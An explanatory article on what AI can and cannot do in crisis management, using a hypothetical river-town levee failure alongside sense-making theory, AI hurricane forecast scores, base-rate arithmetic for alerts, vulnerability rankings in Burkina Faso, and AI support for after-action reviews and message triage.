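# AI in crises: support for human sense-making and the limits of fully automated decisions

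## What is a crisis, and what does it mean to make sense of one?

Crisis management is the work that governments, emergency services, companies and aid organisations do before, during and after events that threaten lives or the running of a society. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now used in much of this work, including to forecast floods, find damaged buildings in satellite images, filter social media posts and draft situation reports. A common view among researchers is that AI is most useful for anticipating crises and for helping organisations learn from them afterwards. During a crisis, it can support people's sense-making, their joint effort to work out what is happening, but it performs poorly in situations unlike those in its data and may become unpredictable if it decides alone.

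Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) state the claim in this form in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a short conceptual paper, with no experiment, about critical infrastructure such as power, water and transport. They use "unpredictable" to mean that in novel conditions a system may fail to act, fall back on a brittle routine, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. For the part about anticipation and learning, they cite two reviews by a single author on machine learning in infrastructure. They cite nothing for the sentence about AI's role during a crisis. The claim may still be right, but its support has to come from elsewhere, and its terms need to be defined first, because no evidence could count against the claim if "novel" meant "whatever the AI got wrong".

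### Emergency and crisis

*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025) provides a usable pair of definitions. It is a report by Science Advice for Policy by European Academies (SAPEA), through which Europe's science academies advise the European Commission. The Commission's Emergency Response Coordination Centre, the hub of the EU's civil protection system, asked for the report. Eight experts wrote it in under six months from a targeted reading of journal articles and other published reports, and outside experts commented on the draft at a workshop.

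SAPEA defines an emergency as a serious and imminent situation that needs immediate action and tends to recur fairly regularly, so professionals can prepare for that type of situation. A crisis occurs when people perceive a severe threat to the basic values or functioning of a society or system and must respond at once under deep uncertainty. Deep uncertainty means roughly that nobody can confidently list the possible outcomes, let alone estimate their probabilities.

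A town on a river that floods most springs can have an emergency one year and a crisis in another, with the same amount of water in the river. In the emergency, the snow melts, the gauges upstream rise, and the forecast gives the height and hour of the crest. The duty officer closes the underpass, moves pumps to the low streets and sends forty households to a school gym, as in other years. In the crisis, a levee (the earth bank that holds the river back) gives way during the night and the power fails. The pumps stop, some gauges stop transmitting, phones work only in some areas, and nobody can say how much of the town will be under water by morning.

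Howitt and Leonard (2012), who have run a yearly course for emergency leaders at Harvard Kennedy School since 2002, make much the same distinction. LoBianco, writing for the school's Center for Public Leadership, reports that they count even large hurricanes, floods and disease outbreaks as "routine" emergencies, because agencies have dealt with them often enough to have trained staff, stockpiles and plans. In these emergencies, leaders can rely on expertise and a chain of command. In a crisis they have to improvise, often with organisations they have never worked with, and Howitt and Leonard warn in their teaching slides that actions fixed in advance may be insufficient or even counter-productive.

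The word "perceive" in the definition of a crisis matters because a crisis need not involve victims or damage, as Boin and 't Hart (2007) point out in *The Crisis Approach*. The anthrax letters and the Washington sniper shootings killed relatively few people, yet fear came close to paralysing parts of the United States for weeks. A routine incident can also grow into a crisis once journalists and politicians treat it as proof that something is wrong with the organisation behind it. A flood model could track the water in every street and still not show that the townspeople have stopped believing the council.

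### How people make sense of events

The standard account of sense-making comes from the organisational theorist Karl Weick's *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations* (1988), which draws much of its material from the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India. Weick starts from the idea that people think by acting. Their preconceptions guide which few of the many cues they notice. They form an account that connects those cues and act on it. The results give them new cues, which they use to confirm or revise the account.

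On the night of the levee failure, the gauge at the bridge shows the river falling. Two other gauges have stopped reporting, and callers report water in a street that has never flooded. A falling river usually means that the crest has passed, which the duty officer has been waiting for, but it can also mean that water is escaping through a breach in the levee. If the crest has passed, flat batteries could explain the missing readings and a blocked drain could explain the water in the street. The readings fit both explanations, and another hour of readings from the same gauge might too. A crew with torches could find out by walking the levee, but the bank may be collapsing and the evacuation needs the same people. Weick describes this as a trade-off between "dangerous action which produces understanding and safe inaction which produces confusion".

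People's actions also change the crisis they are trying to understand. If the officer tells residents of the low-lying streets to drive out over the bridge, the resulting traffic jam becomes part of the crisis.

Revising an account is harder than forming one. Weick argues that when people act publicly, irrevocably and by choice, they build a justification for what they did and then stop questioning it. If staff have announced that a gauge is broken, the last possibility they consider will be that it works. At Bhopal, the managers had committed to keeping a dangerous process secret, partly to avoid alarm. The siren did not sound until gas was leaking into the air. It stopped after five minutes and did not sound again until the gas had been escaping for an hour and a half. The duty officer runs the same risk after telling local radio that the crest has passed.

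Weick (1993), in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, studied a case in which revision failed altogether. In August 1949, a crew of smokejumpers, firefighters who arrive by parachute, landed near a fire in Mann Gulch, Montana. They took it for a "10:00 fire", one they could surround by ten the next morning, and according to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, they explained away the signs that it was something worse. Then the fire crossed the gulch and moved toward them through tall grass, with flames thirty feet high. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, lit a second fire in front of the crew and ordered the men to lie down in its ashes, but nobody did. Thirteen men died, two reached the ridge unburned, and Dodge survived in the ashes.

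The men could see the fire, and the Forest Service's board of inquiry concluded that the order they were given would have saved them. But they had no account of events in which lighting a fire in the path of a fire made sense. Weick argues that the crew's structure of roles was breaking down at the same time, so the men could no longer build such an account together. This is an interpretation of one disaster, and it depends on Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*. Maclean returned to the gulch with the two surviving crewmen almost thirty years later and found that they remembered the minutes before they reached safety less accurately than what followed. Nobody can check what the dead men thought. Still, the case illustrates how correct advice, whether from a foreman or a computer, is of little use to people who cannot fit it into their understanding of what is going on.

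### Situational awareness, sense-making and deciding

SAPEA treats better situational awareness as AI's essential contribution to crisis management, whereas Sharma and Pursiainen speak of support for sense-making. Situational awareness is an accurate current picture of the relevant facts and how they are likely to develop. Anyone can check afterwards whether it was right, for example whether a street flooded or a river crested when predicted. Sense-making produces an account that is plausible enough to act on, and in doing so settles which facts are relevant.

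In the seasonal flood, the difference is hardly noticeable. Everyone already knows what is happening, so a sharper map of water depths directly improves the response. On the levee night, the officer could have exact gauge readings and still misunderstand what was happening. A satellite image of water spreading from a gap in the bank would immediately settle the question, and a system that picked out that image in time would greatly help the officer make sense of the situation. But SAPEA notes that satellites may show how far a flood extends without showing how many people lack safe drinking water.

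The options in a decision depend on the account of what is happening. If the flood crest has passed, the officer chooses between sending tired crews home and keeping them on until dawn. If the levee has failed, the officer chooses which streets to evacuate first. If the account is wrong, a computer could rank the options flawlessly and still be ranking the wrong ones. Weick makes a similar complaint about research on organisations. In his view, most of it begins and ends with decision making and overlooks what people think they are deciding about.

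SAPEA goes further and concludes that AI still lacks the flexibility to reframe a problem once the initial approach proves inadequate. It cites a 1995 book by Weick, which supports the point about what crises demand of people but, being thirty years old, is not evidence of what AI can do now. The conclusion about AI is therefore the working group's own judgement.

### Degrees of novelty

No sharp border separates an emergency from a crisis. In *Leadership in Routine Emergencies and Crises*, Howitt, Leonard and Giles (2017) place events on a spectrum by how novel they are. Howitt and Leonard's teaching material describes three ways novelty arises, which place different demands on a model trained on past data.

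One kind of crisis is a familiar event of unusual size. LoBianco gives the Los Angeles fires of early 2025 as an example. American agencies fight thousands of wildland fires every year, but these needed far more people and equipment than anyone had planned for. For the river town, it would be a flood two metres above the highest mark on record. A forecasting model would still have the right quantities, such as rainfall and river level, but their values would be outside the range of its past data.

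Familiar events can also occur in a new combination. In Japan in 2011, an earthquake and tsunami set off the nuclear disaster at Fukushima. The levee failure and the power cut are another example. The records may include many levee failures and many power cuts but no night with both, in which case they contain no information on how much worse a levee failure becomes when pumps lose power and gauges stop reporting.

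There are also events that nobody had imagined. LoBianco gives the example of COVID-19, which responders at first mistook for a more familiar kind of outbreak. The example is imperfect, since governments had been writing pandemic plans for years. COVID-19 may fit better in Sharma and Pursiainen's category of risks that people know exist but fail to recognise as risks.

Whether an event is novel also depends on the person or model dealing with it. A levee failure may be new to the duty officer but familiar to a hydraulic engineer, and the data behind the town's flood model may or may not include similar failures. If it doesn't, the result is distribution shift, a difference between the model's training data and the data it receives in use. An event can therefore be new to the model but familiar to the responders. The reverse also happens, as when a model has been trained on levee failures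 from around the world and the officer has never seen one. The claim that AI fails in novel conditions is about what is new to the model, so a test of that claim has to establish this separately from whether the responders were surprised.

### Four steps that a machine can take over

"Using AI in a crisis" can mean anything from a better rain gauge to a system that orders an evacuation. SAPEA uses a four-step cycle, and a town can automate any one step without automating the others.

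| Step | Seasonal flood | Levee failure and power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Gauges send river levels every few minutes | Some gauges are silent, so callers and crews fill the gaps |
| Analysing it | A model forecasts the height and hour of the crest | The model still assumes an intact levee |
| Choosing | A rule links each river level to an action | The rule has no entry for a river that falls because it is escaping |
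| Carrying out | Sirens sound and phones receive an alert | Sirens have no power, so crews knock on doors |

A system provides decision support when it gathers and analyses information, and perhaps recommends an action, but a person makes the choice. A decision is fully automated when a machine both chooses and acts without a person's approval or routine supervision.

SAPEA acknowledges that the cycle assumes one operator and a stable context, while a crisis involves many people and machines at once. Handing more steps to machines can then lower performance, because people lose track of the situation and coordination breaks down. Weick's account suggests that automating a step may also remove a chance for people to learn, since the crew that walks the levee gathers information while carrying out an order.

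Oversight arrangements differ in what a person has to do before the machine acts, or can do afterwards. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four:

- **Fully automated, or human-out-of-the-loop:** the machine chooses and acts without a person's approval or routine supervision.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** the machine acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene.
- **Human-in-the-loop:** the machine cannot act until a person approves.
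- **Human-in-command:** people set the goals, limits and escalation rules within which the machine works.

Human-on-the-loop and human-in-the-loop systems behave differently when the person doesn't respond. Suppose the power cut severs the control room's link to a floodgate that runs on its own battery. With a human on the loop, the gate closes at its set level with nobody watching, whereas with a human in the loop, it stays open because nobody can approve closing it. Either outcome could be wrong, depending on whether closing the gate would keep the river out or trap water that has already come through the levee. Human-in-command works at another level and can be added to either arrangement, since Sharma and Pursiainen expect real systems to combine modes or switch between them. In the town, it would mean that the council had decided before the spring what the gate should do if the link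 failed.

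## How does AI help before and after a crisis?

Most work before and after a crisis leaves time to check what a computer produces, and people can usually correct an error before anyone acts on it. The duty officer on the night of the levee failure does not have that time. A council that settles its floodgate rule before the spring can test the rule, argue about it and change it. Forecasters can learn from decades of recorded weather, and reviewers study events whose outcome is already known.

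The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts found an error of this kind in its AI weather model. In 2025 the model forecast the paths of hurricanes well, but it forecast their strength so poorly that historical averages would have done better, writes the meteorologist Michael Lowry in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). In August 2026 the developers introduced a correction that cut the error in strength by a factor of three in tests on storms from 2025. The correction did not yet cover the model's ensemble, a set of parallel forecasts that professionals find more useful, so Lowry advised readers to stay wary of the ensemble's intensity forecasts for the rest of the season. Comparing the model with a whole season of storms lets forecasters find a fault like this and work around it.

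### How a learned weather model makes a forecast

A conventional weather model starts from the current state of the atmosphere and uses physical equations to calculate how heat, moisture and wind will change, which takes hours on a supercomputer. A learned model starts from the same kind of data but replaces the equations with a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that developers tune until the output matches past weather. It takes only minutes, and some versions run on a desktop computer, as Freedman (2025) reports in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*.

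*Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) describes two such models from Google DeepMind, GenCast and FGN. GenCast takes two snapshots of the global atmosphere, twelve hours apart, and produces the next one. It then drops the oldest snapshot, treats its own output as the newest and produces another. If X₀ is the atmosphere now and X₁ the atmosphere one step later, the probability of a whole sequence is a product of single steps:

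p(X₁, X₂, X₃ … | X₀, X₋₁) = p(X₁ | X₀, X₋₁) × p(X₂ | X₁, X₀) × p(X₃ | X₂, X₁) × …

An error in an early snapshot therefore carries over into all the later ones.

Small differences in today's weather can grow into large ones by next week, so GenCast and FGN both produce many forecasts. GenCast begins each step with random noise and removes it in stages until a plausible next snapshot of the weather remains. FGN works in six-hour steps. It varies its forecasts by randomly changing its networks' adjustable numbers and by combining four separately trained networks. If 40 out of 50 forecasts show a storm reaching Florida, a forecaster can read this as an 80% chance, provided that the model is well calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, storms with an 80% forecast arrive about 80% of the time.

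The training has to reward a model for representing its uncertainty accurately. FGN's developers used a score that takes the average distance between the forecasts and what happened, then subtracts half the average distance between the forecasts. Lower scores are better, so the model is penalized more for wrong forecasts when they agree with each other. Suppose 30 millimetres of rain fall. Two forecasts of 20 millimetres are each off by 10 and are identical, so they score 10. Forecasts of 20 and 40 millimetres are also off by 10 each, but they are 20 apart, so they score 0.

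AI weather models still depend on physics-based ones. FGN trained first on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that the European centre made by combining old observations with a physics-based model. Dan Brown, who heads operations at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), notes in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that physics-based models produced the baseline on which the AI models trained.

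Early learned models predicted a hurricane's track much better than its intensity, meaning the speed of its strongest winds. Kate Musgrave, a researcher at Colorado State University who analyses such models, explains in KIOS's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends, the future of forecasting is AI* (2025) that large-scale features of the atmosphere steer a storm, and the models represented those features well. She attributes the Google model's better results on intensity to extra training data on how past hurricanes developed.

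### The 2025 and 2026 hurricane seasons

NHC forecasts the position and intensity of every storm in its area every six hours, up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares these forecasts with the "best track", its staff's final reconstruction of where each storm went and how strong it was. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) scored DeepMind's model this way, alongside the official forecasts and the main physics-based models. The table gives the average track error for 2025 in nautical miles (one nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres).

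| Ocean and lead time | DeepMind | NHC forecasters | European physics model | US physics model (GFS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 26.4 | 31.1 | 37.8 | 46.0 |
| Atlantic, 2 days | 41.4 | 49.2 | 65.2 | 78.9 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 66.5 | 81.4 | 102.7 | 128.6 |
| Atlantic, 4 days | 111.7 | 113.9 | 126.2 | 221.3 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 173.1 | 168.5 | 174.5 | 362.3 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 45.3 | 52.6 | 71.0 | 78.2 |
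| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 87.3 | 111.9 | 136.1 | 159.1 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's three-day forecasts had about 35% less error than the European physics model's and about half the error of the American model's. At five days, DeepMind was barely more accurate than the European model and slightly less accurate than the human forecasters. In the eastern Pacific, its advantage was still large at five days. The five-day Atlantic averages are based on only 59 forecasts, many for the same few storms, so small differences between them mean little. DeepMind's model also became available only after each season had begun, and the comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific.

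Raw errors depend on how difficult the season's storms were. NHC therefore also calculates skill, the percentage by which a forecast improves on a simple statistical model that has no information about the current atmosphere:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline's three-day forecasts for the Atlantic missed by 293.5 nautical miles. Relative to that error, DeepMind's skill was about 77%, the forecasters' was 72% and the European model's was 65%.

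These figures allow a rough check of Google DeepMind's (2026) claim that its three-day cyclone forecasts are as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. In the Atlantic, its three-day error of 66.5 nautical miles was close to the European model's two-day error of 65.2. The gain over human forecasters was smaller, about half a day. Its five-day forecasts in the Atlantic were hardly better than those of the European model or the human forecasters.

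The comparison with people does not fully separate human skill from the AI's, because NHC began to use AI models in its operations in late June 2025. Its forecasters had DeepMind's output for much of the season, so the accuracy of the official forecast partly depended on how well they used it.

The results for intensity were closer. In three-day forecasts for the Atlantic, DeepMind and the forecasters were both off by 14.6 knots on average, and the best American hurricane model, a specialised physics-based system, was off by 16.2. The European physics model was off by 29.6 knots, barely better than the statistical baseline at 31.0. In the eastern Pacific, the forecasters beat DeepMind at every lead time, and at least one of the specialised physics models also beat it at three days and beyond.

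*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), the paper that introduced FGN, had already reported that FGN gained about a day in track accuracy over GenCast. A later evaluation, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), compared FGN with the European centre's physics-based ensemble on 41 cyclones from 2025. For about 90% of them, FGN gave a higher probability to the places where the storm went than the ensemble did. But both FGN and GenCast forecast winds that were too weak at short and intermediate lead times, which seems inconsistent with NHC's good intensity scores for DeepMind. One possible explanation is that the models' grid points, about 28 kilometres apart at the equator, are too widely spaced to capture a hurricane's narrow ring of strongest winds, while extra training on hurricane records can correct the intensity figure that NHC scores.

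The evidence for 2026 is thinner because NHC takes months to publish a season's scores. It published those for 2025 at the end of March 2026. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, calculated preliminary scores up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined. Local 10 reports that DeepMind's track error at five days was up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's, while its intensity forecasts were only about as good. Most of the storms included were probably in the Pacific. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named storms in the Atlantic over the whole season, and WPTV's *Atlantic hurricane season ends with one hurricane* (2026) counts twenty in the eastern Pacific alone. The 2026 scores therefore mainly repeat the strong Pacific result of 2025, and they don't show whether the model has an advantage five days ahead in the Atlantic.

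DeepMind's AI model performed well on Isaias, the one Atlantic hurricane of 2026. It pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models initially forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). The National Hurricane Center (NHC) built its first forecast around the AI model and predicted a Category 2 hurricane before the storm had a name. Isaias peaked at Category 3 and came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle, as a Category 2. The NHC had taken a similar risk in 2025 with Hurricane Melissa, which it expected to reach Category 5 while the storm was still in Category 1. Melissa did reach Category 5 and devastated parts of Jamaica. Forecasters remember such successful forecasts, but Wallace Hogsett, the NHC's science and operations officer, said that performance over a whole season matters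 more than performance in one storm.

Lowry told KJZZ that meteorologists don't know why the AI models get a forecast right or wrong. Forecasters therefore have to rely on the models' past scores. Hundreds of correct ordinary forecasts give a forecaster good reason to use a model for the next ordinary one, but they are much weaker evidence that it will be right about an extreme outside its training record.

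### From a forecast to early action

Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center compare the output of several models, both AI and physics-based, and write one official forecast. Based on that forecast, they issue a watch about 48 hours before they expect storm surge or tropical-storm-force winds to arrive, and a warning about 36 hours before. Local officials then decide whether to open shelters, close bridges or tell people to leave.

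At this point consistency matters as well as accuracy, because a county that starts an evacuation based on the morning forecast can't easily undo it when the afternoon forecast points elsewhere. Forecasters therefore move the official track gradually, accepting some loss of accuracy. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track error overall, but its forecasts shifted far more than NHC's. Franklin judged that the official forecast settled on the right track sooner. For Isaias, by contrast, NHC director Michael Brennan said in KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* that the AI models had been more consistent from run to run than the physics-based ones. So it seems too early to call either type steadier in general.

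Forecasters also have to tell the public how wrong they might be. NHC does this by drawing a cone around a storm's expected track. The cone is built from circles, each sized to contain two-thirds of NHC's forecast errors over the previous five years. For the 2026 Atlantic season, the circle has a radius of 95 nautical miles at three days and 200 at five. People far from the centre line may still need to prepare.

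Some governments and aid agencies go further by using anticipatory action, in which they agree in advance on a trigger, a response and the money to pay for it. The river town might agree to release funds for buses and sandbags if there is a 60% chance that the river will rise above four metres within three days. It then doesn't have to approve the spending while the water rises. UNDRR's *Burkina Faso 2025*, a short review by the UN's disaster-risk office, recommends that the country use such triggers to release national funds, so that it relies less on paying for relief after the damage.

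An action that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth triggering, on average, when the probability of the event is greater than C/L. Moving pumps to the low streets might cost $2,000 and prevent $200,000 of damage, so it pays at any probability above 1%. An evacuation that costs a quarter of the harm it would prevent needs a probability above 25%. This rule is a simplification, since it puts lives and money on one scale and ignores the trust lost through false alarms. Still, it explains one of the more useful findings in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, that FGN's economic advantage over GenCast was greatest for actions that are cheap compared with the loss, and at longer lead times. Early preparation for a cyclone usually meets both conditions.

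Flood forecasting takes two models. A weather model forecasts the rain, and a second model estimates how much of it will reach the river and when, which depends on the soil, the snow, the shape of the valley and anything people have built across it. SAPEA warns that a system that forecasts floods well in one river basin may fail in another, because the hydrology, sensor coverage or historical data differ. Good hurricane scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would forecast floods on the town's own river. To find out, the town would have to run a learned flood model on past seasons, measure the error in the height and hour of each crest at each lead time, and compare the results with the physics-based forecast it already receives.

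A better forecast does not automatically reduce harm. The US National Hurricane Center gave about three days' notice of Hurricane Melissa's rapid strengthening, and the storm still killed dozens of people in Jamaica. An extra day of warning helps people who have transport and somewhere to go.

### Why most alerts for rare events are false

Hurricane forecasters usually know there is a storm by the time they issue a track forecast. That gives them an advantage over a system that monitors for rare events, such as levee failures or unusual disease outbreaks, because the system must first detect the event among many days when nothing happens.

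Suppose a detector catches 90% of events and raises a false alarm on 5% of quiet days. Over 20,000 days, or about 55 years, it would perform as follows.

| | Event on 1 day in 20 | Event on 1 day in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 1,000 | 20 |
| Events the detector catches | 900 | 18 |
| False alarms | 950 | 999 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 49% | 2% |

The detector is exactly as good in both columns. In the second column the quiet days so outnumber the events that even a small false-alarm rate produces 999 false alerts for 18 true ones. In general, if b is the share of days with an event (the base rate), h the share of events that the detector catches and f the share of quiet days with a false alarm, then:

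share of alerts that are true = h × b / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

Detecting every occurrence of the rare event instead of 90% of them would barely change the share of alerts that are true, which would still be about 2%. Reducing false alarms would help far more, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for half the alerts to be true. A vendor that advertises only "90% detection" therefore leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know, including the false-alarm rate.

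An alert that is right only about 2% of the time can still be useful. It raises the probability of an event about eighteenfold, from 0.1% to 1.8%, which is enough to justify moving the pumps in the earlier example but nowhere near enough to justify an evacuation. The sensible response is often to look more closely. If a second detector with the same error rates also raised an alert, the probability would rise to about 24%, assuming the two detectors make mistakes independently. But two models trained on the same archive may well raise false alarms on the same days, so sending someone to look at the levee could tell responders more than a second model would.

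With enough cases, people can check whether forecast probabilities match how often events happen. In 2025, NHC's forecasters made 664 forecasts of the chance that a patch of disturbed Atlantic weather would become a tropical cyclone. Their two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated. Over seven days, storms formed more often than the forecasters expected when they gave a chance of 10–30%. People made these forecasts, but an agency can check a machine's probabilities in the same way if the event is common enough. It would take decades to collect even twenty examples of an event that happens once in a thousand days.

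### When there is no right answer to learn from

Before a disaster, governments and aid agencies also want to know which communities are most vulnerable, meaning most likely to suffer and least able to cope. A ranking of communities by vulnerability cannot be checked against a later event the way a forecast of a storm's track can.

*Comparing hierarchical and inductive methods reveals fundamental differences in social vulnerability rankings* (Savelberg, Casali and colleagues, 2025) tests how much the choice of method matters. It ranks the 351 communes of Burkina Faso, a country with droughts, floods and an armed conflict, using the same underlying data and two common indices. INFORM, an index from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sorts its indicators into categories that experts chose based on theory. SoVI, the Social Vulnerability Index, relies more on the data and uses principal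 component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the combinations of indicators that account for most of the variation between places.

In 2020, the SoVI and INFORM rankings of 75% of the communes differed by more than 100 places. A commune in the top 20 on one index could rank between 225th and 330th on the other. The most vulnerable communes under SoVI had many displaced people and had often suffered conflict, climate hazards and malnutrition. The highest-ranked communes under INFORM were spread across the country and ranked high largely because of inequality, dependence on aid and other vulnerable groups.

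Savelberg and colleagues found no pattern in these shifts, so one list is not simply the reverse of the other. The 75% figure is still surprising, because only about half of the communes would differ by more than 100 places between two random orders. The result would make sense if many communes ranked high on one index and low on the other, but the paper does not report this. The exact percentage therefore deserves some caution, although the lists disagree widely in any case.

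More data or a stronger AI model would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what should count. Both indices let a good score on one indicator make up for a bad one on another. Savelberg and colleagues ask whether access to television helps a commune cope with an influx of displaced people. Deaths in a past disaster can't serve as a neutral test, since they also depend on where the disaster struck. UNDP (2025), the UN's development agency, used AI and machine learning to build another vulnerability index for Burkina Faso and compared the results with other indicators. Such a comparison can expose an odd result, but if the established indicators disagree this much, agreement with one of them doesn't show that the new index is right.

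The choice has consequences because money is short. According to Humanitarian Action, the UN's site for aid plans, agencies selected 165 of the 351 communes as priorities for 2025. A shift of 100 places in the ranking could move a commune across a cutoff like that. An AI system can calculate such a ranking in seconds and show how it changes under different assumptions, which would help the people who must choose among them. The ranking becomes harmful if officials treat one version as a measurement, like the height of a river.

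### Learning from the record

After a crisis, what a machine can learn depends largely on the quality of the record. Hurricane forecasting has an unusually good record in the best track, which NHC uses to score its forecasts. The best track is also used to train new models, and Brennan considers this one reason why DeepMind's intensity forecasts improved on those of earlier AI models. HCCA, a forecasting aid that combines several models, learns from the record more simply. It weights each model by its past performance and tries to correct that model's usual biases. HCCA had the best intensity forecasts in Franklin's preliminary scores for 2026.

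The river town's record of the levee failure is messier and consists of gauge readings, emergency calls, radio recordings, photographs, the duty officer's notes and people's memories. An organisation investigating what happened usually writes an after-action review, a report on what its staff expected, what occurred and what they should change. AI can help with several parts of this work.

The first is finding relevant reports. A keyword search for "siren failed" misses a report that says "residents heard no warning". A language model can convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. The search then returns the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. The town could use this to search thousands of incident reports from other places for floods in which both the levee and the power supply failed.

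The base-rate problem also applies here, but it does less harm. If a search tool with the same error rates as the detector above searched 10,000 reports, ten of them relevant, it would return nine relevant reports and about 500 irrelevant ones. An analyst can read through these over a few weeks and discard most of them, whereas a duty officer cannot evacuate a town for each of 500 false alarms. The relevant report that the tool misses is a greater worry, because nobody will notice that it is missing.

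A language model can reconstruct a timeline by extracting each event with its time, location and source document, then sorting the entries. The main difficulty is usually that the clocks disagree. If the call centre's clock ran seven minutes fast, a call about water in the street may appear to come after an officer's announcement that the flood's crest had passed, even though it came before. Reviewers would then excuse a decision they should question. Software can flag such conflicts, but somebody has to find out which clock was right. Language models also sometimes produce details that appear in none of the documents, so every entry needs a link to its source.

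To compare many reviews, analysts or a model label each one with problems from a common list, such as "radio failure" or "unclear command", and count how often the problems occur together. The counts depend on what the writers chose to mention. If twelve of forty reviews mention radio trouble, the radios may have worked in the other twenty-eight, or the writers may have thought the trouble too ordinary to include.

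Counterfactual simulation estimates what would have happened if one thing had been different. The town might want to know how deep the water would have been if the pumps had kept their power. A hydraulic model, which calculates the flow of water from physical equations, can simulate the same night without the power failure. A model that only learned which conditions occurred together in past floods could give a badly misleading answer about what the pumps would change. Pumps run hardest when the streets are flooding, so heavy pumping coincides with deep water in the data, and the model might predict that more pumping makes the flood worse.

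The hurricane scores don't show whether these tools match human analysts. A fair test would have two analysts and the model each build a timeline independently from the same files. Comparing the two analysts' timelines would show how much competent people disagree. The testers would then count the events each timeline missed, the times it got wrong and the entries that had no basis in the files. They should also record how long the analysts needed to check and repair the model's draft, since a timeline produced in minutes saves little if it takes weeks to verify. An agency that has not run such a test has better grounds for using AI to find documents for a person to read than for accepting the AI's summary of why the response failed.

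Even an accurate timeline does not establish the cause. Suppose the siren lost power and eleven people drowned in the low streets. Perhaps a working siren would have saved them, but they may have been asleep, been unable to leave, or believed the officer's announcement on the radio. Reviewers can't tell from one night how otherwise similar streets would have fared with and without a siren. A language model that reads the whole file will readily name a cause, but the fluency of its account is not evidence. Data from other floods could help if enough towns kept comparable records and the review also covered nights when sirens failed and nobody died, which collections of incident reports tend to leave out.

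Official records have gaps even when nobody is hiding anything. NHC's best track deliberately smooths out short-term movements, and it may place a strong hurricane five or ten miles from where its eye was. When a storm changes unexpectedly, NHC can issue a special advisory between its regular forecasts, but the annual scores still use the original forecast. These rules are sensible for measuring average accuracy, but somebody studying how forecasters react to surprises would need other material. In an ordinary organisation the gaps are less systematic, because the people who write the log also have reputations to protect, and much of what they say in a crisis is never written down. At Bhopal, where the managers kept a dangerous process secret, a system that searched the company's files would have had the same gap.

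A lesson can also be correct but apply only to the last crisis. The town might conclude from its review that every siren needs a battery and that residents should leave their homes as soon as they hear one. That would be good advice for another levee failure. In a gas leak, however, people may be safer indoors with the windows shut, and a reliable siren would send them outside. An AI system given only flood reviews would have no information about this. It might identify the problem if its library included chemical accidents and somebody asked what other emergencies the siren might be used for.

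## What can AI add to sense-making while a crisis is under way?

On the night of the levee failure, calls, photographs and gauge readings reach the duty officer faster than the staff can read them, whereas reviewers can later spend weeks on the town's files. If 3,000 messages arrive between midnight and two in the morning, four people who each read one message a minute will get through 480. The best argument for AI in the operations room is that it can process the other 2,520, which nobody would otherwise read.

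The same software then determines what the officer sees. Messages it drops or blurs never reach the officer, and a clear map gives little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

### From the first call to the map on the wall

The work starts with collecting the messages. Software turns emergency calls into text, translates them and puts them together with social media posts, radio reports and drone images. This saves hours of typing, but the software can only collect what people manage to send. If N people live in a district, a share d of them need help, and a share c of those get a message out, then:

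messages = N × d × c

Suppose 2,000 people live on the hill and another 2,000 in the low streets. On the hill, 5% need help and 40% of those get a message through, so the operations room receives 40 messages. In the low streets, 60% need help, but only 2% of those get a message through because the water has reached the phone cabinets, so the room receives 24. A map of messages would show the hill as the worse-hit district, although twelve times as many people need help in the low streets.

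Staff can learn from silence once they know how much traffic to expect. If phones in the low-lying streets normally connect to the network thousands of times an hour and the count drops to zero, the officer has good reason to send a crew. Software can detect this drop, but only if somebody has set it up to count missing messages as well as those that arrive.

People may also lose access to an AI tool during a crisis. In UCP Knowledge Network's interview *Responsible AI for Disaster Management*, Tina Comes, who chaired SAPEA's working group, points out that Europe often depends on technology developed elsewhere, which could suddenly become unavailable. A town that sends every call to a language model in a distant data centre faces a similar problem on a smaller scale, since the power cut that helped cause the crisis may also cut the connection.

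Next, a filter removes duplicates, jokes and messages about other towns. Suppose 600 of the 3,000 messages matter and the filter keeps 95% of those 600. Staff then have 570 messages to read, but the filter has discarded 30 useful ones along with 2,400 irrelevant ones. Losing 30 at random would hardly matter, but a filter trained on past floods is most likely to drop the messages that least resemble its training examples, such as a farmer's report that field drains are running backwards. Staff can check by reading a random sample of the discarded messages, though a sample of 50 would include at least one of the 30 only a little less than half the time.

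Many messages have no coordinates, so software matches phrases like "behind the old mill" to a list of place names and puts a pin on the map. Messages with neither coordinates nor a recognisable place name get no pin. A pin based on a place name looks the same as one from a phone's GPS, though the GPS pin may be accurate to within ten metres and the other may be on the wrong side of a river. A circle around each pin's possible locations would show the difference.

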